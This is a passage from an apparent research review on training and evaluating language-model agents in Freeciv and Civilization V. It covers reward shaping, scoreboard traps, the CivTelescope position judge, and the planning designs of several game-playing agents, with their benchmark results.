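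Suppose there is no discounting and the estimated chance of winning goes from 0.25 to 0.40, 0.35 and 0.70 before the game ends. The extra rewards are 0.15, −0.05, 0.35 and −0.70, which add up to −0.25. A win is now worth 0.75 and a loss −0.25, so a win is still worth exactly 1 more than a loss. The agent also gets feedback during the game about which moves improved its position.

This method can safely use even the flawed sum from the four-path example. Suppose a win earns a reward of 1, and the potential is the sum of progress, which starts at zero. If the researcher sets the final potential to zero, the shaping rewards cancel out, so full commitment earns 1 in total and the even split earns 0. If the researcher forgets to reset the final potential, the even split earns 2.0 from shaping, while full commitment earns 1.0 from shaping and 1.0 from winning, so the two policies tie.

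Ng and colleagues also proved that any extra reward for a move that doesn't have this form will change the best policy in some task. A researcher who knows more about a particular game may still find another reward that doesn't change the best policy there. Klassen explains that potential-based shaping also preserves nearly optimal policies, which matters because training seldom finds the best one.

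The theorem does not guarantee that an agent will learn quickly, or at all. Suppose the potential assigns far too much value to soldiers. The agent is rewarded as soon as it trains them, and the matching deduction comes only when it loses them or the game ends, perhaps 200 turns later. The two cancel over the whole game, but an agent with limited training may never learn to do more than build armies. Klassen notes that learning would be easy if the potential equalled the true value of each position under the best play. But a researcher who knew those values would have little need to train the agent.

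Liu and colleagues faced this problem in practice when they used changes in a potential to train their Freeciv agent. A setting, λ, controls how much later changes count when the algorithm evaluates a decision. With λ at 1, the changes cancel completely, and the potential serves only as a baseline to compare with the final score. They chose 0.9 so that the agent would learn more from changes soon after each decision. This gives faster feedback, but errors in the potential can then affect what the agent learns.

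Their agent's target was also its score at the end of the game. Reward shaping preserves the researcher's original goal, so it can't turn an agent that maximizes score into one that tries to win.

Other players also limit the guarantee. Lu, Schwartz and Givigi (2011) note that the 1999 theorem covers a single agent in a Markov decision process, where the chances of what happens next depend only on the current state and action. Rivals with fixed policies can be treated as part of that environment. If the rivals are also learning, shaping doesn't change the best response to any given set of opponents, but it can change which strategies the players end up with. For example, two neighbours might settle into a lasting peace or a lasting arms race, and in either case neither could do better by changing course alone. A potential that is higher when a player has more soldiers could make the arms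 race more likely.

### Is winning one goal or several?

Qi and colleagues call Freeciv "multi-goal" because it has several victory conditions, and they classify StarCraft II as lacking this feature. *A Methodology for Player Modeling based on Machine Learning* (2013), a thesis on Civilization IV, gives its agents different behaviours for pursuing that game's six victory conditions. These descriptions are useful for explaining how people play, but the victory conditions are alternative means to a single goal, since a player who wins by culture gains nothing more from also completing a spaceship.

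In a truly multi-objective problem, each objective matters in itself. A self-driving car should reach its destination quickly, use little energy and avoid hurting anyone, and doing well on one objective does not make the others unnecessary. An ordinary reward is a *scalar*, or single number, but researchers often represent multi-objective problems with a *vector reward*, which has a separate number for each objective. *Policy Invariance under Reward Transformations for Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning* (Mannion, Devlin and colleagues) studies reward shaping in this setting.

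Researchers disagree about whether a scalar reward is enough for intelligent behaviour in general. In *Reward is Enough* (2021), David Silver, Satinder Singh, Doina Precup and Richard Sutton argued that intelligence and its associated abilities can be understood as serving to maximize reward. In one example, an agent receives 1 point for every round pebble it collects. To collect as many as possible, it might have to recognize pebbles, understand tides, use tools and persuade people to help, so complex abilities could develop from a very simple reward. They also argued that a scalar can represent a weighted combination of objectives, and that a method for maximizing scalar rewards is more general than methods designed for special cases.

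In *Scalar reward is not enough*, Vamplew, Smith and colleagues (2022) accept that a scalar reward can produce some abilities, such as learning and imitation. They reject the claim that scalar reward is the general case, because a scalar is a vector with one entry. Their main mathematical objection is that adding up objectives with fixed weights rules out some reasonable compromises.

Suppose a player can choose among three plans. The first scores 10 for wealth and 0 for safety, the second scores 0 for wealth and 10 for safety, and the third scores 4 for each. A player who needs at least some of both would choose the third plan. But if the reward is a weighted sum of the two scores, with weights that add up to 1, the third plan always gets 4 and the better of the other two always gets at least 5, so no choice of weights selects the third plan.

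Here the player needs both wealth and safety, but a weighted sum can't express how they depend on each other. The problem was different in the four-path example, where the player needed an extreme and the weighted sum favoured a compromise by rewarding paths the player did not need.

The objection is strongest against linear weights. A scalar equal to the lower of the two scores would give the plans 0, 0 and 4, so the agent would choose the compromise. But Vamplew and colleagues also point out that no scalar can represent some preferences, such as a strict order of priority. Suppose a player wants the best possible chance of winning and cares about keeping treaties only when two plans offer exactly the same chance. If a win is worth 1 and keeping a treaty is worth 0.01, the agent will give up half a percentage point of its chance of winning to keep the treaty. A smaller weight reduces this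 loss, but with any weight above zero the agent can still give up some chance of winning to keep a treaty.

Silver and colleagues have the stronger argument when an agent only has to win, because a reward of 1 for a win expresses that goal completely. The objection from Vamplew and colleagues applies once the researcher also wants the agent to keep its treaties or avoid unnecessary wars.

Vector rewards may still help an agent learn to win. Vamplew and colleagues note that an agent with separate rewards can pursue one goal while learning about others, and then adapt quickly if its goal changes. An agent pursuing a science victory could keep learning what advances culture, and switch to a culture victory if a rival captured its spaceport. It would still need to estimate which path gave it the better chance of winning.

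## Can a model that predicts later outcomes give a better reward than the score?

Instead of rewarding an agent for its in-game score or the final result, researchers can train a second model to predict how a game will turn out and reward the agent whenever the prediction improves. Liu and colleagues tried this in Freeciv. Their model predicted the player's final score on turn 120, so their study tests whether an agent learns better from a forecast of the score than from the score itself, but not whether it learns to win from either.

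### Scoreboard traps

A *scoreboard trap* is a pair of positions in which the one with the higher score now leads to the worse outcome later. Freeciv's scoring rules make such pairs easy to produce. In the source code of Freeciv 2.6.6, a citizen is worth 1 point, a technology 2 and a wonder 5. Under civ2civ3, the ruleset used in the main experiments, training Settlers takes two citizens from a city, so a player preparing to found a second city immediately loses two points, even if that city later adds many times that number.

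Liu and colleagues looked for traps in eight games, comparing a number that players can see during the game with the eventual outcome.

| Game | Visible number | Pairs that are traps |
|---|---|---|
| Backgammon | Lead in the race to bring pieces home | 8% |
| Catan | Public victory points | 14% |
| Chess | Value of the pieces on the board | 16% |
| Hearts | Penalty points compared with the table | 18% |
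| Freeciv | In-game score | 26% |
| 2048 | Running score | 31% |
| Go (9×9 board) | Area held | 39% |
| Othello | Lead in discs | 68% |

In Othello, the player with fewer discs went on to win about two times in three. The ranking of the games is rough because deliberately weak programs played most of them, and the Hearts players chose cards at random. Stronger players might fall into fewer traps, or different ones.

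The rate in Freeciv falls sharply over the game, from 55 per cent in the first tenth, when the score is slightly worse than a coin toss, to 29 per cent just before halfway and 8 per cent in the last tenth. Much of this decline results from how the rate is measured, since a player on turn 120 still has most of the points they had on turn 110.

These pairs come from different games, so a trap might only mean that one player had better land that had not yet made a difference. To rule this out, Liu and colleagues also compared their agents' training games that began from the same save, at the same turn. Traps made up 18 to 23 per cent of those pairs up to turn 69 and 7 to 10 per cent after that, so the players' own decisions create traps too.

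The evidence that longer games have more traps is weaker. The trap rate rose from 30 per cent in 60-turn games to 54 per cent in 80-turn games, but there were only ten games of each length. The rate was 26 per cent in the main set of 40 games, even though these lasted 120 turns.

### Replaying a saved position

Comparing two positions requires playing on from each, and a single continuation may be lucky. Liu and colleagues built CivHarness, software that saves a Freeciv game and restarts it as often as needed. It runs eight continuations from each saved position, each with a different random seed. The built-in AI takes over the player's side and plays to turn 120, and the average of the eight final scores is the position's value.

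A pair counts only if the two averages differ by more than twice their combined standard error. If that error is 2 points, positions worth 30 and 24 form a usable pair, but positions worth 30 and 27 do not. This rule removes pairs whose order could easily be due to chance, but it also means the trap rates describe only pairs with a clear difference.

CivHarness does the replaying during training, so the finished agent doesn't need a copy of the game to look ahead, as Branavan and colleagues' program does.

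The replays measure how well the built-in AI would do from a position, which may differ from how well the agent would do. A position that needs careful defence could be worth 30 points when the built-in AI plays it and nothing when a small language model plays it and loses its only city. Liu and colleagues reduced this problem by adding the agent's own games to the training data. Because each of those games supplies only one outcome, the team required a gap of at least six points.

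### Language models mostly follow the score

Liu and colleagues used these outcomes as the correct answers to train a judge called CivTelescope, a small language model (Qwen2.5-7B) that reads descriptions of two positions and predicts which will end with the higher score. Each description lists every player's score, along with the gold, technologies, cities and units of the player being judged. They trained the judge on 10,800 pairs of positions. The two positions in each pair came from different games and were at most ten turns apart. Because a language model's answer can depend on which option comes first, they tested each pair in both orders and averaged the results.

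The same test, on games the judge had not seen, included five OpenAI models and the judge's base model without the extra training. The figures below are percentages of correct answers.

| Judge | Ordinary pairs | Trap pairs | Trap pairs, after a warning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B, untrained | 76.6 | 26.0 | Not tested |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 79.2 | 25.8 | 31.7 |
| GPT-5.5 | 80.5 | 26.2 | 34.7 |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 82.3 | 29.3 | 35.5 |
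| GPT-5.6 Sol | 80.2 | 33.0 | 37.8 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 81.8 | 34.3 | 37.8 |
| CivTelescope | 87.8 | 77.5 | Not tested |

Guessing would give 50 per cent in each column, and always picking the higher score would give 100 on ordinary pairs and 0 on traps. The untrained models' results are much closer to those of always picking the higher score. The warning that the visible score can mislead and that the future outcome determines the correct choice helped by only 3 to 9 points. The models may not have been able to identify which other features of a Freeciv position to use.

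CivTelescope was right on traps 2.3 to 3.0 times as often as the other models. (The study's "1.3–2.0 times more accurate" is the same ratio minus one.) But if only 26 per cent of pairs are traps, as in the main set of games, going by the score alone is right 74 per cent of the time. At the accuracies in the table, CivTelescope, the trained judge, would be right about 85 per cent of the time, 11 points better than the score. GPT-6 Astra, the strongest general model, would be right about 69 per cent of the time, which is worse than the score.

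General models did better on some traps in familiar board games. GPT-5.6 Sol got 60 per cent of chess traps and 81 per cent of Othello traps right, but only 49 per cent of ordinary Othello pairs. It may have learned that a big lead in discs is a bad sign and applied that rule too broadly.

Liu and colleagues then tested which information CivTelescope relied on. With every score hidden, it still got 68.7 per cent of traps right, so most of the information it needs comes from cities, technologies and other non-score information. With only the scores visible, its accuracy on traps fell to 11.3 per cent.

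The source of the training answers also mattered. On a smaller set of 3,592 pairs, one copy of the judge learned from replayed outcomes and another from GPT-5.6 Sol's judgments of the same pairs. The first scored 61.0 per cent on traps and the second 39.1 per cent. The second copy had mostly learned GPT-5.6 Sol's mistake, and the same could happen to agents trained on a stronger model's judgment of their progress.

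Comparing two positions may also be easier for a model than predicting a score for each. When the same base model was trained to predict a position's terminal score directly, it got 52.0 per cent of traps right, compared with 68.8 per cent for CivTelescope on the same pairs. However, the score-predicting model was trained on only 2,583 positions and fitted those far better than new ones, so more data might have closed some of the gap.

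CivTelescope's skill carried over only partly to different rules. On games under Freeciv's older "classic" rules, it got 59.2 per cent of traps right, compared with 24.1 per cent for its untrained base and 48.8 per cent for GPT-6 Astra. The uncertainty interval for its lead over the best general model ran from −8 to +21 percentage points. On ordinary pairs under those rules, CivTelescope did worse than its untrained base in the sample, getting 74.1 per cent right compared with 81.8 per cent.

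### From comparisons to a reward

A judge that only picks the better of two positions needs a further step to produce a reward. Liu and colleagues converted its choices into points by comparing each new position with four *reference positions*, which came from nearby turns and had known terminal scores.

Suppose those four scores are 7, 15, 24 and 33, and the judge gives the new position a 95, 80, 40 and 15 per cent chance of beating the respective reference positions. The average, 57.5 per cent, is the new position's rank among them. Its potential, Φ, is the score 57.5 per cent of the way up the sorted list of reference scores, which is about 21.5.

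If the agent improves enough to beat all four references every time, Φ stops changing. The software therefore looks for a new set every four updates, using recent games. It adopts the new set only if the resulting potential still ranks other recent games in roughly the right order.

The next step is to give each decision an *advantage*, an estimate of how much better it turned out than expected. Training makes decisions with a positive advantage more likely. For the first decision in a game that passes through positions s₀, s₁ and so on up to s_T, and ends with score R, the advantage is

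A = [Φ(s₁) − Φ(s₀)] + λ[Φ(s₂) − Φ(s₁)] + λ²[Φ(s₃) − Φ(s₂)] + … + λ^T [R − Φ(s_T)]

If the potential goes from 20 to 18, then 22, then 26, the final score is 27, and λ is 0.9, the first decision gets −2 + 3.6 + 3.24 + 0.73, or about 5.6. The position looks worse just after the decision, but the later gains outweigh the drop.

The formula comes from *High-Dimensional Continuous Control Using Generalized Advantage Estimation* (Schulman, Moritz and colleagues, 2015). The paper explains that the formula gives little weight to changes more than about 1/(1 − λ) steps after a decision, which is ten decisions when λ is 0.9. For a decision 50 steps before the end, the final correction has a weight of only 0.9^50, or about 0.005. What an agent learns about its opening therefore depends almost entirely on the judge, even though the stated target is the terminal score.

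The potential predicts the terminal score poorly early in the game. From turn 10 to turn 29, the rank correlation between the two was only about 0.1, where 0 means no relation and 1 means the same order. The correlation for the current score was about 0.35. For full games, Liu and colleagues therefore also tried mixed rewards, which start with the scoreboard or the end-of-game reward and gradually shift weight to the judge. The judge's weight is 5 per cent on turn 20, 50 per cent on turn 35 and 95 per cent on turn 50.

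### Did the judge train better agents?

Each agent went through the four training stages described earlier, with 20, 40, 80 and then 120 turns left to play. Each stage had 12 rounds of 64 games against three built-in AI players. Liu and colleagues repeated the training with three random seeds, and tested each agent before and after every stage on 45 positions from games it had not seen. The gain is the difference between the two tests, in points of terminal score.

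| Reward | Gain, 20 turns left | Gain, 40 left | Gain, 80 left | Gain, 120 left | Final score, full game |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| End of game only | 0.53 | 7.11 | 5.04 | 2.87 | 23.21 |
| Scoreboard | 2.72 | 3.68 | 0.83 | 4.87 | 23.29 |
| Judge | 0.62 | 3.61 | 8.94 | 2.77 | 21.30 |
| Scoreboard, then judge | – | – | – | 5.21 | 22.37 |
| End of game, then judge | – | – | – | 5.15 | 23.35 |

The judge's best result was a gain of 8.94 with 80 turns left, 77 per cent more than the gain from the end-of-game reward. That stage starts on turn 40, when traps are still common and the judge can already distinguish between positions. Agents rewarded by the judge gained more than agents given the end-of-game reward with all three seeds and on 81 per cent of the test positions.

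But the agents started this stage with different scores, because each continued from where training on its own reward had left it. The judge's agents had gained only half as much as the end-of-game agents in the previous stage, so some of the 8.94 points may be catching up. The judge's three runs gained 5.4, 9.9 and 11.6 points. If the study lists its runs in the same order throughout, the run that gained 11.6 finished on 52.4, the lowest score of any agent trained on a single reward up to that stage, and must have started near 40.8, almost exactly the untrained model's score. A fair test would start training on each of the three rewards from the same agent.

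The advantage disappears over full games. The three best agents had final scores of 23.35, 23.29 and 23.21, and only the first had trained with the judge. The agent trained on the judge alone finished about two points lower and was wiped out in 9.7 per cent of its games, compared with 4.2 per cent for the end-of-game agent and 3.5 per cent for the scoreboard agent.

Liu and colleagues write that the mixed rewards score highest, which is true of the gains in the last stage (5.21 and 5.15, against 4.87 for the scoreboard). But the scoreboard's three runs ranged from 2.5 to 6.3, and the mixed-reward runs continued from agents trained with the judge, not the scoreboard. The judge alone is a more even comparison because it shared that starting point. Both mixed rewards beat it with every seed, by 2.4 points on average. This is good evidence against using the judge in the opening, but it doesn't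 show that adding the judge improves on the scoreboard.

The final scores also don't match the gains. The first mixed reward and the judge alone started from the same agents, so their final scores should differ by 2.4 points, as their gains do. In the table they differ by 1.1. Separate test runs could explain this, but that would mean chance can move a final score by about a point, far more than the gap between the top three scores.

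Scores seem to depend heavily on the opening. The untrained model averaged 40.7 points when it took over a saved game on turn 40, but 7.4 when it played from the first turn. The best trained agents reached about 23. So the judge helped most in games that the agent took over on turn 40, and it had the least information about the opening, which the agents played worst.

### Why an accurate judge may still be a poor teacher

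In the agents' own full games, the current score ranked eventual outcomes better than the judge did at every stage. From turn 50 to 69, the current score's rank correlation with the final score was 0.78, compared with 0.54 to 0.60 for the judge. This is somewhat at odds with CivTelescope's strong results on trap pairs.

The luck of the start probably explains part of the difference. Between turns 50 and 69 in these games, only 4 per cent of pairs from different starts were traps, compared with 22 per cent of pairs from the same start. The score is very good at showing which agent began on better land, but the agent can't learn anything useful from that. It needs to know which decisions were better from a given start, and the score is more often misleading about those. The judge provided the most information beyond the score at the stage with 80 turns left, which was also where it helped most.

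Accuracy alone doesn't make a reward useful, either. *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* (Razin, Wang and colleagues, 2025) studies reward models, which score a language model's answers during training. It proves that training can be arbitrarily slow even with a perfectly accurate reward model, if that reward model gives nearly the same reward to all the answers the language model is likely to produce. A less accurate reward model can make training faster if its rewards for those answers differ more.

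Something similar may have happened in Freeciv. In one full-game run, Liu and colleagues replaced reference positions scoring 7 to 33 with a set scoring 2 to 36 and kept the same judge. The agent's training score, which had been falling by 0.06 points a round, then rose by 0.06 points a round. A second run improved with either set. Two runs are too few to settle the matter, and Razin and colleagues studied rewards for single answers, not for moves in a long game. Still, even a judge that picks the right position every time would give the agent little to learn from if all the agent's positions received nearly the same potential.

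Results outside games suggest that replaying saved positions can help more clearly. In *FOCUS*, Jiang, Jurayj and colleagues (2026) trained language-model agents for search, legal reasoning and finding faulty code. Their software restarts tasks from the saved points expected to reveal most about the errors of a critic, a network that estimates how well a task will go from a given point. With the same amount of generated text, a 9-billion-parameter model trained this way answered 55.4 per cent of questions correctly on the search test BrowseComp-Plus, compared with 48.2 per cent when the reward came only at the end. On legal reasoning the figures were 56.5 and 52.4 per cent, although the new method was slightly behind on the hardest legal questions and tied on one of the two code measures.

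The critic in *FOCUS* keeps learning from the current agent's continuations. In the Freeciv study, the reference positions changed as the agent improved, but much of the judge's information came from games played by the built-in AI. An agent that plays quite differently from that AI may reach positions that such a judge values incorrectly.

### Trained agents against prompted ones

The trained agents all scored between 21.3 and 23.4 points, far more than any agent that relied on prompting alone. Liu and colleagues tested the untrained Qwen3-8B with five kinds of prompting, including the two language agents that came with CivRealm and a version of SAGA. The model did best with SAGA, scoring 13.2, and scored 7.6 with plain instructions.

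The judge doesn't explain the improvement, because agents trained on the end-of-game score alone reached 23.2. Much of it may be basic competence with the controls. The game rejected between 6 and 42 per cent of the prompted agents' actions, compared with at most 0.5 per cent of the trained agents'. Among the prompted agents, SAGA had both the best score and the most rejected actions, so its plans may have been better than its results. Liu and colleagues also rebuilt the published agents for their own interface and ran them on a small model. The comparison shows that training helps a model of this size, but it gives little evidence of how the same prompting would work with a frontier model.

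### From a higher score to a win

In a game that stops at its turn limit, an agent whose score has risen from 7 points to 23 wins only if every rival has fewer than 23. Liu and colleagues report scores and eliminations but not wins, and their reward counts only the agent's own points.

The 120-turn limit also hides slower routes to victory. Longturn's *Server Options*, the manual for a related version of the game called Freeciv21, gives turn 5,000 as the default limit and offers a cultural victory as an option. In Freeciv 2.6.6's source code, a spaceship adds to the score only once it arrives. A player whose spaceship would land on turn 150 therefore gets no points for it on turn 120, and a judge trained on those scores gets no training signal to reward it.

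The replay method could train the judge to predict how many continuations the player wins, instead of their average terminal score. The potential would then be an estimate of the player's chance of winning, which is the ideal measure discussed earlier. The Civilization V CivBench already uses estimated chances of winning to rate models, though not to train them.

Some evidence suggests that predicting success helps in training. *From Outcomes to Steps* (Liu, Kai and colleagues, 2026), which studied household, shopping and other computer tasks, found that ordinary critics performed close to chance when comparing actions far from the end of a task. Adding a prediction of whether the agent would eventually succeed raised success rates by up to 4.1 percentage points. However, those tasks have no rivals racing to finish first.

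Counting wins would also take many more continuations. With eight from each position, two positions with win chances near 50 per cent would have to differ by about 50 percentage points to pass the study's test for a clear difference. Detecting a 10-point difference would take about 200 continuations from each position, and each continuation might have to run for several hundred turns.

Even then, the answer would depend on who plays the continuations. If the built-in AI rarely tries to build a spaceship, it will win few replays from a position that is ideal for a science victory, and the judge will learn to rate such positions poorly. The same problem would arise if the agent played the continuations itself, until it learned to win that way. For the judge to value several victory conditions fairly, the replays need players who can pursue each of them and choose between them, and nobody has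 yet trained such a player for a full empire-building game.

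## How do language models play, and which decisions are really theirs?

Harnesses differ in how many decisions they leave to the language model. In some, the model orders every unit's next move, while in others it picks a general aim and the game's built-in AI carries it out. An agent that loses its capital with the first kind of harness and one that wins with the second may be running on equally capable models.

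Four designs cover most of this range. Qi and colleagues gave a model control of each unit in Freeciv. In *Vox Deorum*, Chen, Cheng and colleagues (2025) had a model set only the strategy in Civilization V. *SAGA* splits the work among many calls to a model, with a separate plan for each area of the game. In *Compiled Agency*, Huang and Xiao (2026) asked models to write a program that plays Freeciv on its own. Other researchers give a model only one area of the game. For example, Wang and colleagues had a model negotiate for its civilization in Unciv.

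| Design | What the model decides | What other software decides | When the model works |
|---|---|---|---|
| CivRealm's agents | Each order to each unit | Which orders are legal | Every turn, for every unit |
| Vox Deorum | Intended victory, priorities, research, social policies, diplomatic manner | Movement, combat, city production, declarations of war | Once a turn |
| SAGA | Goals, plans and individual orders | Descriptions of the map, alarms, legal orders | Every turn, with a review every six turns |
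| Compiled Agency | The rules of a program | Every order in the game | Only before the game |

The same decision works out differently in each. Suppose a city guarded by one unit has nearly finished a Settler when an enemy soldier appears three tiles away. The player can finish the Settler and found a new city soon, or build a second defender first.

### One model for each unit

BaseLang is the simpler of the two language agents that came with CivRealm. It assigns each unit a separate instance of GPT-3.5-turbo with its own history of earlier moves. The instance reads a description of the five-by-five square of tiles around its unit and writes out a thought and some reasoning. It then either searches a stored manual and past records or picks one of the available orders. When the history grows too long, the software condenses it into a summary.

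That square reaches only two tiles in each direction, so the guard's instance gets no information about a soldier three tiles away. Once the soldier comes closer, the guard may fortify or walk off to explore. The instances cannot send each other messages, so they cannot coordinate the guard's choice with the city's choice of what to build.

Mastaba, the second agent, adds an adviser, which is another instance of the model. At the start of each turn, the adviser reads a national summary of cities, units and enemies, including whether an invasion is under way, and sends suggestions to all the other instances. Each unit's view also widens to 15 by 15 tiles, condensed into nine blocks. In the example, the guard's instance would now read that an enemy is nearby, and the adviser could recommend defence. But each instance still chooses alone, so two cities could both switch from building Settlers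 to building soldiers.

Qi and colleagues ran 50 games with each agent, five on each of ten maps. Mastaba reached a larger population, a bigger army and a higher score than BaseLang. In the games they illustrate, Mastaba had explored and settled more land by turn 113 than BaseLang had by turn 210. An overview of the whole empire probably helped, but it's unclear how much of the gain came from the adviser, because Mastaba also had the wider map view and special examples in its instructions for Settlers, Workers and Explorers.

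Survival time is a poor way to compare Mastaba and BaseLang, because Freeciv sends pirates against a player whose score passes a threshold. Mastaba grew faster, so it met the pirates earlier and failed to hold them off. In some games BaseLang outlived it because its score stayed too low to trigger an invasion.

This design tests whether a model can turn general knowledge into a long series of small, coordinated orders. When the empire collapses, though, it's unclear whether the strategy was bad or the units carried it out badly. Qi and colleagues don't report token counts (tokens are the words or parts of words that providers charge for), but the number of calls grows with the empire. Chen and colleagues put a typical mid-game player in Civilization V at about 10 cities and 50 units, and estimate that directing each city and unit would take at least ten times as many requests as their own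 design.

GPT-3.5 is also several generations old, so its failures are weak evidence about current models. Andrews and colleagues report that newer models give the detailed orders themselves in the Civilization VI CivBench, which takes thousands of tool calls a game.

### Strategy from the model, moves from the built-in AI

In Vox Deorum, a language model sets the strategy and the game's built-in AI moves the units. Chen and colleagues used Vox Populi, a community modification of Civilization V with a much improved built-in AI, and replaced only that AI's strategy module. Amato and Shani divided the work in a similar way in 2010, but their learner could choose only among four ready-made personalities.

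After each turn the model reads a report on every player's progress towards victory, the known cities, the military situation and recent events. It can choose which victory to pursue, the next technology and the next social policy. It can also change the civilization's diplomatic persona, a set of numbers for traits such as boldness, loyalty and willingness to go to war. It picks from a list of named economic and military strategies, which change the weights in the built-in AI's search for good moves. The model's only memory is its previous decision and the reason it gave.

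If an enemy is near the city, the model might keep the EarlyExpansion strategy, which favours Settlers, and add AtWar, which favours soldiers. The built-in AI then weighs the two strategies to decide what the city builds. If the model chooses LosingWars instead, expansion stops. The model does not position the city's guard in any of these cases.

Chen and colleagues print one turn of this kind in full. On turn 12 the model was playing Poland and expanding, and a Warrior from the rival Songhai was close to its capital. The model noted that relations were neutral and that a Slinger was defending the city, judged that there was no immediate threat, and changed nothing. That may have been sensible, but the built-in AI had placed the Slinger there and was free to move it.

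The study covers 2,327 complete four-player games on small maps. The built-in AI ran three of the players in each game. GPT-OSS-120B set the fourth player's strategy in 983 games, GLM-4.6 in 425, and the built-in AI in 919 as a baseline. Games lasted about 375 turns on average, and the fourth player survived in 97 to 98 per cent of them, whichever system set its strategy.

After adjusting for the strengths of different civilizations, Chen and colleagues found that GPT-OSS-120B won 2.7 percentage points less often than the baseline and GLM-4.6 won 1.6 points less often. Neither difference was statistically significant, and the researchers describe the results as tied. Their reported p-values imply 95 per cent confidence intervals of very roughly −7 to +1 points and −7 to +3 points. The models therefore performed close to the built-in AI in these games, but their true win rates could be several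 points lower.

A near-tie could mean that the models chose strategy about as well as the built-in AI, or that strategy hardly matters once a competent program handles the tactics. GPT-OSS-120B's choices clearly affected the course of the game, which counts against the second explanation. It spent far more of its time pursuing conquest than the baseline did, and conquest's share of its victories was 31.5 percentage points higher.

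A later benchmark by much the same team, the Civilization V CivBench (2026), tests the point more directly with a *null agent*, which keeps the same tactical AI but leaves its strategic settings at their defaults and picks technologies and policies at random. The null agent was rated 1339, against 1500 for the full built-in AI. As such ratings are usually read, the built-in AI would do better in about 72 per cent of pairings. All seven language models in the benchmark, including Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Kimi-K2.5, rated above the null agent, and none was clearly better than the built-in AI. Strategy therefore matters in this game, and the models supply some of it. But the null agent would still do better than the built-in AI in more than a quarter of pairings, which shows that much of the playing ability comes from the tactical AI.

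Vox Deorum tests whether a model can read a long report and set sensible priorities, but not whether it could manage a battle or a city. It can also make a model look worse than it is, because the model cannot declare war or propose a treaty itself, and the built-in AI may start a war before the model has prepared for one. Some errors are the models' own. Chen and colleagues saw that losing models occasionally chose WinningWars, which favours attack over defence, and that this hastened their defeat. In the example above, that choice could send the city's only guard out to fight.

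GPT-OSS-120B used an average of 20.4 million input tokens and 0.56 million output tokens per game, while GLM-4.6 used 11.7 million and 0.25 million. GPT-OSS-120B used more partly because it could change only one setting per call. Chen and colleagues put its cost at about $0.86 a game, although their token counts and prices come to $0.93. The report for each turn gets longer as the empire grows and can reach 100,000 tokens late in the game, which leaves less room for a record of earlier turns.

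### Separate plans for separate areas

SAGA returns to having the model issue every order, but organizes the work more tightly than Mastaba does. It addresses three weaknesses of earlier agents, which read maps badly, neglected slow investments during emergencies, and repeated the same mistakes from game to game.

Ordinary code converts map coordinates into short sentences to help the model. For example, a Settler's description might place the nearest friendly city seven tiles south and a village two tiles north-east. The code also flags an enemy unit that has moved well away from its own cities, since it may be coming to attack. Each unit's controller, a separate call to the model, receives only the sentences about that unit.

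A central planner starts each turn with a brief summary of the empire and can request detailed figures on the cities, the army or research. It then writes separate plans for the cities, their garrisons, civilian units, field armies and government. Every six turns, the model checks whether the agent has met its recent goals and, in a separate call, sets new ones, such as producing three Settlers and two granaries within ten turns. Decisions about technology and diplomacy follow these longer-term goals directly.

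An enemy soldier three tiles from the city would trigger an emergency, because the limit is four tiles. The software then interrupts the six-turn cycle, and the model reviews its goals in light of the alert. The military plan can change while the city plan still calls for a Settler, but both plans need the same city's production. Instructions written by the researchers largely determine how this conflict is resolved. Under these instructions, the city controller must not change what it is building once work has begun, except in an emergency such as a visible enemy. The goal-setting call may switch to "survival" only after losing a city or confirming that enemy combat units threaten one.

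*SAGA* compares its planner with five others, all rebuilt for Freeciv with the same unit and city controllers. Each planner played ten games of up to 150 turns on one map, using Doubao-Seed-1.8. The three highest-scoring planners then repeated the test with the weaker GPT-4o-mini, playing five games each. The scores below are averages of the in-game score on the last turn, and the token counts come from the first test.

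| Agent | How it plans | Score, Doubao-Seed-1.8 | Score, GPT-4o-mini | Planning tokens per game |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SAGA | Separate plans, requests for detail, periodic goals | 60.7 | 51.2 | 367,000 |
| CoS | Running summaries of past turns | 47.8 | 28.8 | 281,000 |
| HIMA | Proposals from three advisers, merged into one plan | 43.7 | 27.4 | 387,000 |
| Optimus-2 | A queue of sub-goals | 41.5 | – | 312,000 |
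| Mastaba | One adviser with a very short summary | 39.0 | – | 76,000 |
| EpicStar | Memories of similar positions | 35.4 | – | 270,000 |

With the stronger model, SAGA's lead in score over CoS and HIMA could be due to chance (p = 0.06 and 0.10). Its clearest advantage was in buildings, where it averaged 16.3 against 7.5 for the next best agent, which fits the aim of protecting slow investments. When the team removed the periodic goals, buildings fell to 5.9 and technologies fell from 13.4 to 5.9, while the army grew slightly. When SAGA couldn't request details, its score dropped to 30.9, below all five rivals.

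Even the full version sometimes chose badly between defence and growth. In one of its two worst games, the main cities kept producing unnecessary units, while frontier cities received garrisons but no walls and eventually fell. In the other, barbarian attacks put the empire on the defensive for the rest of the game, and research stalled.

After each game, SAGA also writes an analysis of what went right and wrong, and it uses up to four of these analyses to prepare for the next game. Over five games, its score rose from 57 to 90. Adding the same step to other agents raised HIMA's score from 31 to 81 and CoS's from 35 to 80, so most of the benefit did not depend on the rest of SAGA. EpicStar's score fell from 23 to 17 with the same addition. SAGA improved between its first and fifth games on each of four maps. But each series replayed a single map, so some of the improvement may have come from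 learning where the good land and the dangers were.

The design tests whether a model can divide limited resources and stick to a plan through interruptions, but it doesn't show how much of this behavior comes from the researchers' instructions. SAGA's token count includes the planning, goal-setting and review calls but leaves out the controllers for individual units and cities. If an empire averaged 15 units and cities, and each used one 1,000-token controller call per turn, the controllers would add 2.25 million tokens over 150 turns, about six times the reported total. The team reports scores but no wins.

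### Programs that play without the model

Huang and Xiao have the model do its work before the game. A coding agent receives a description of Freeciv, an interface to it and an empty file. With no set time limit, it plays practice games, studies what happened and writes a program. The program then plays 16 new games against the built-in AI without calling the model, and Huang and Xiao count how many it wins by conquest.

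GPT-6 Astra went through this process three times for one-on-one games at normal difficulty, and each of its programs won all 16 games. Claude Fable 5's programs won 4.7 per cent of their games on average. At the easier novice level, three programs by GPT-5.6 Sol won 9, 15 and 2 games.

Astra's result is by far the strongest that any of these four designs has produced in Freeciv, and it came on the same CivRealm software in which the GPT-3.5 agents had collapsed. The programs also did well in seven other settings, winning 221 of the 300 games that reached a result; another 36 had no result. They did worse mainly when a second opponent joined. Since only conquest counted as a win, the experiment doesn't show whether a model can choose among several ways to win.

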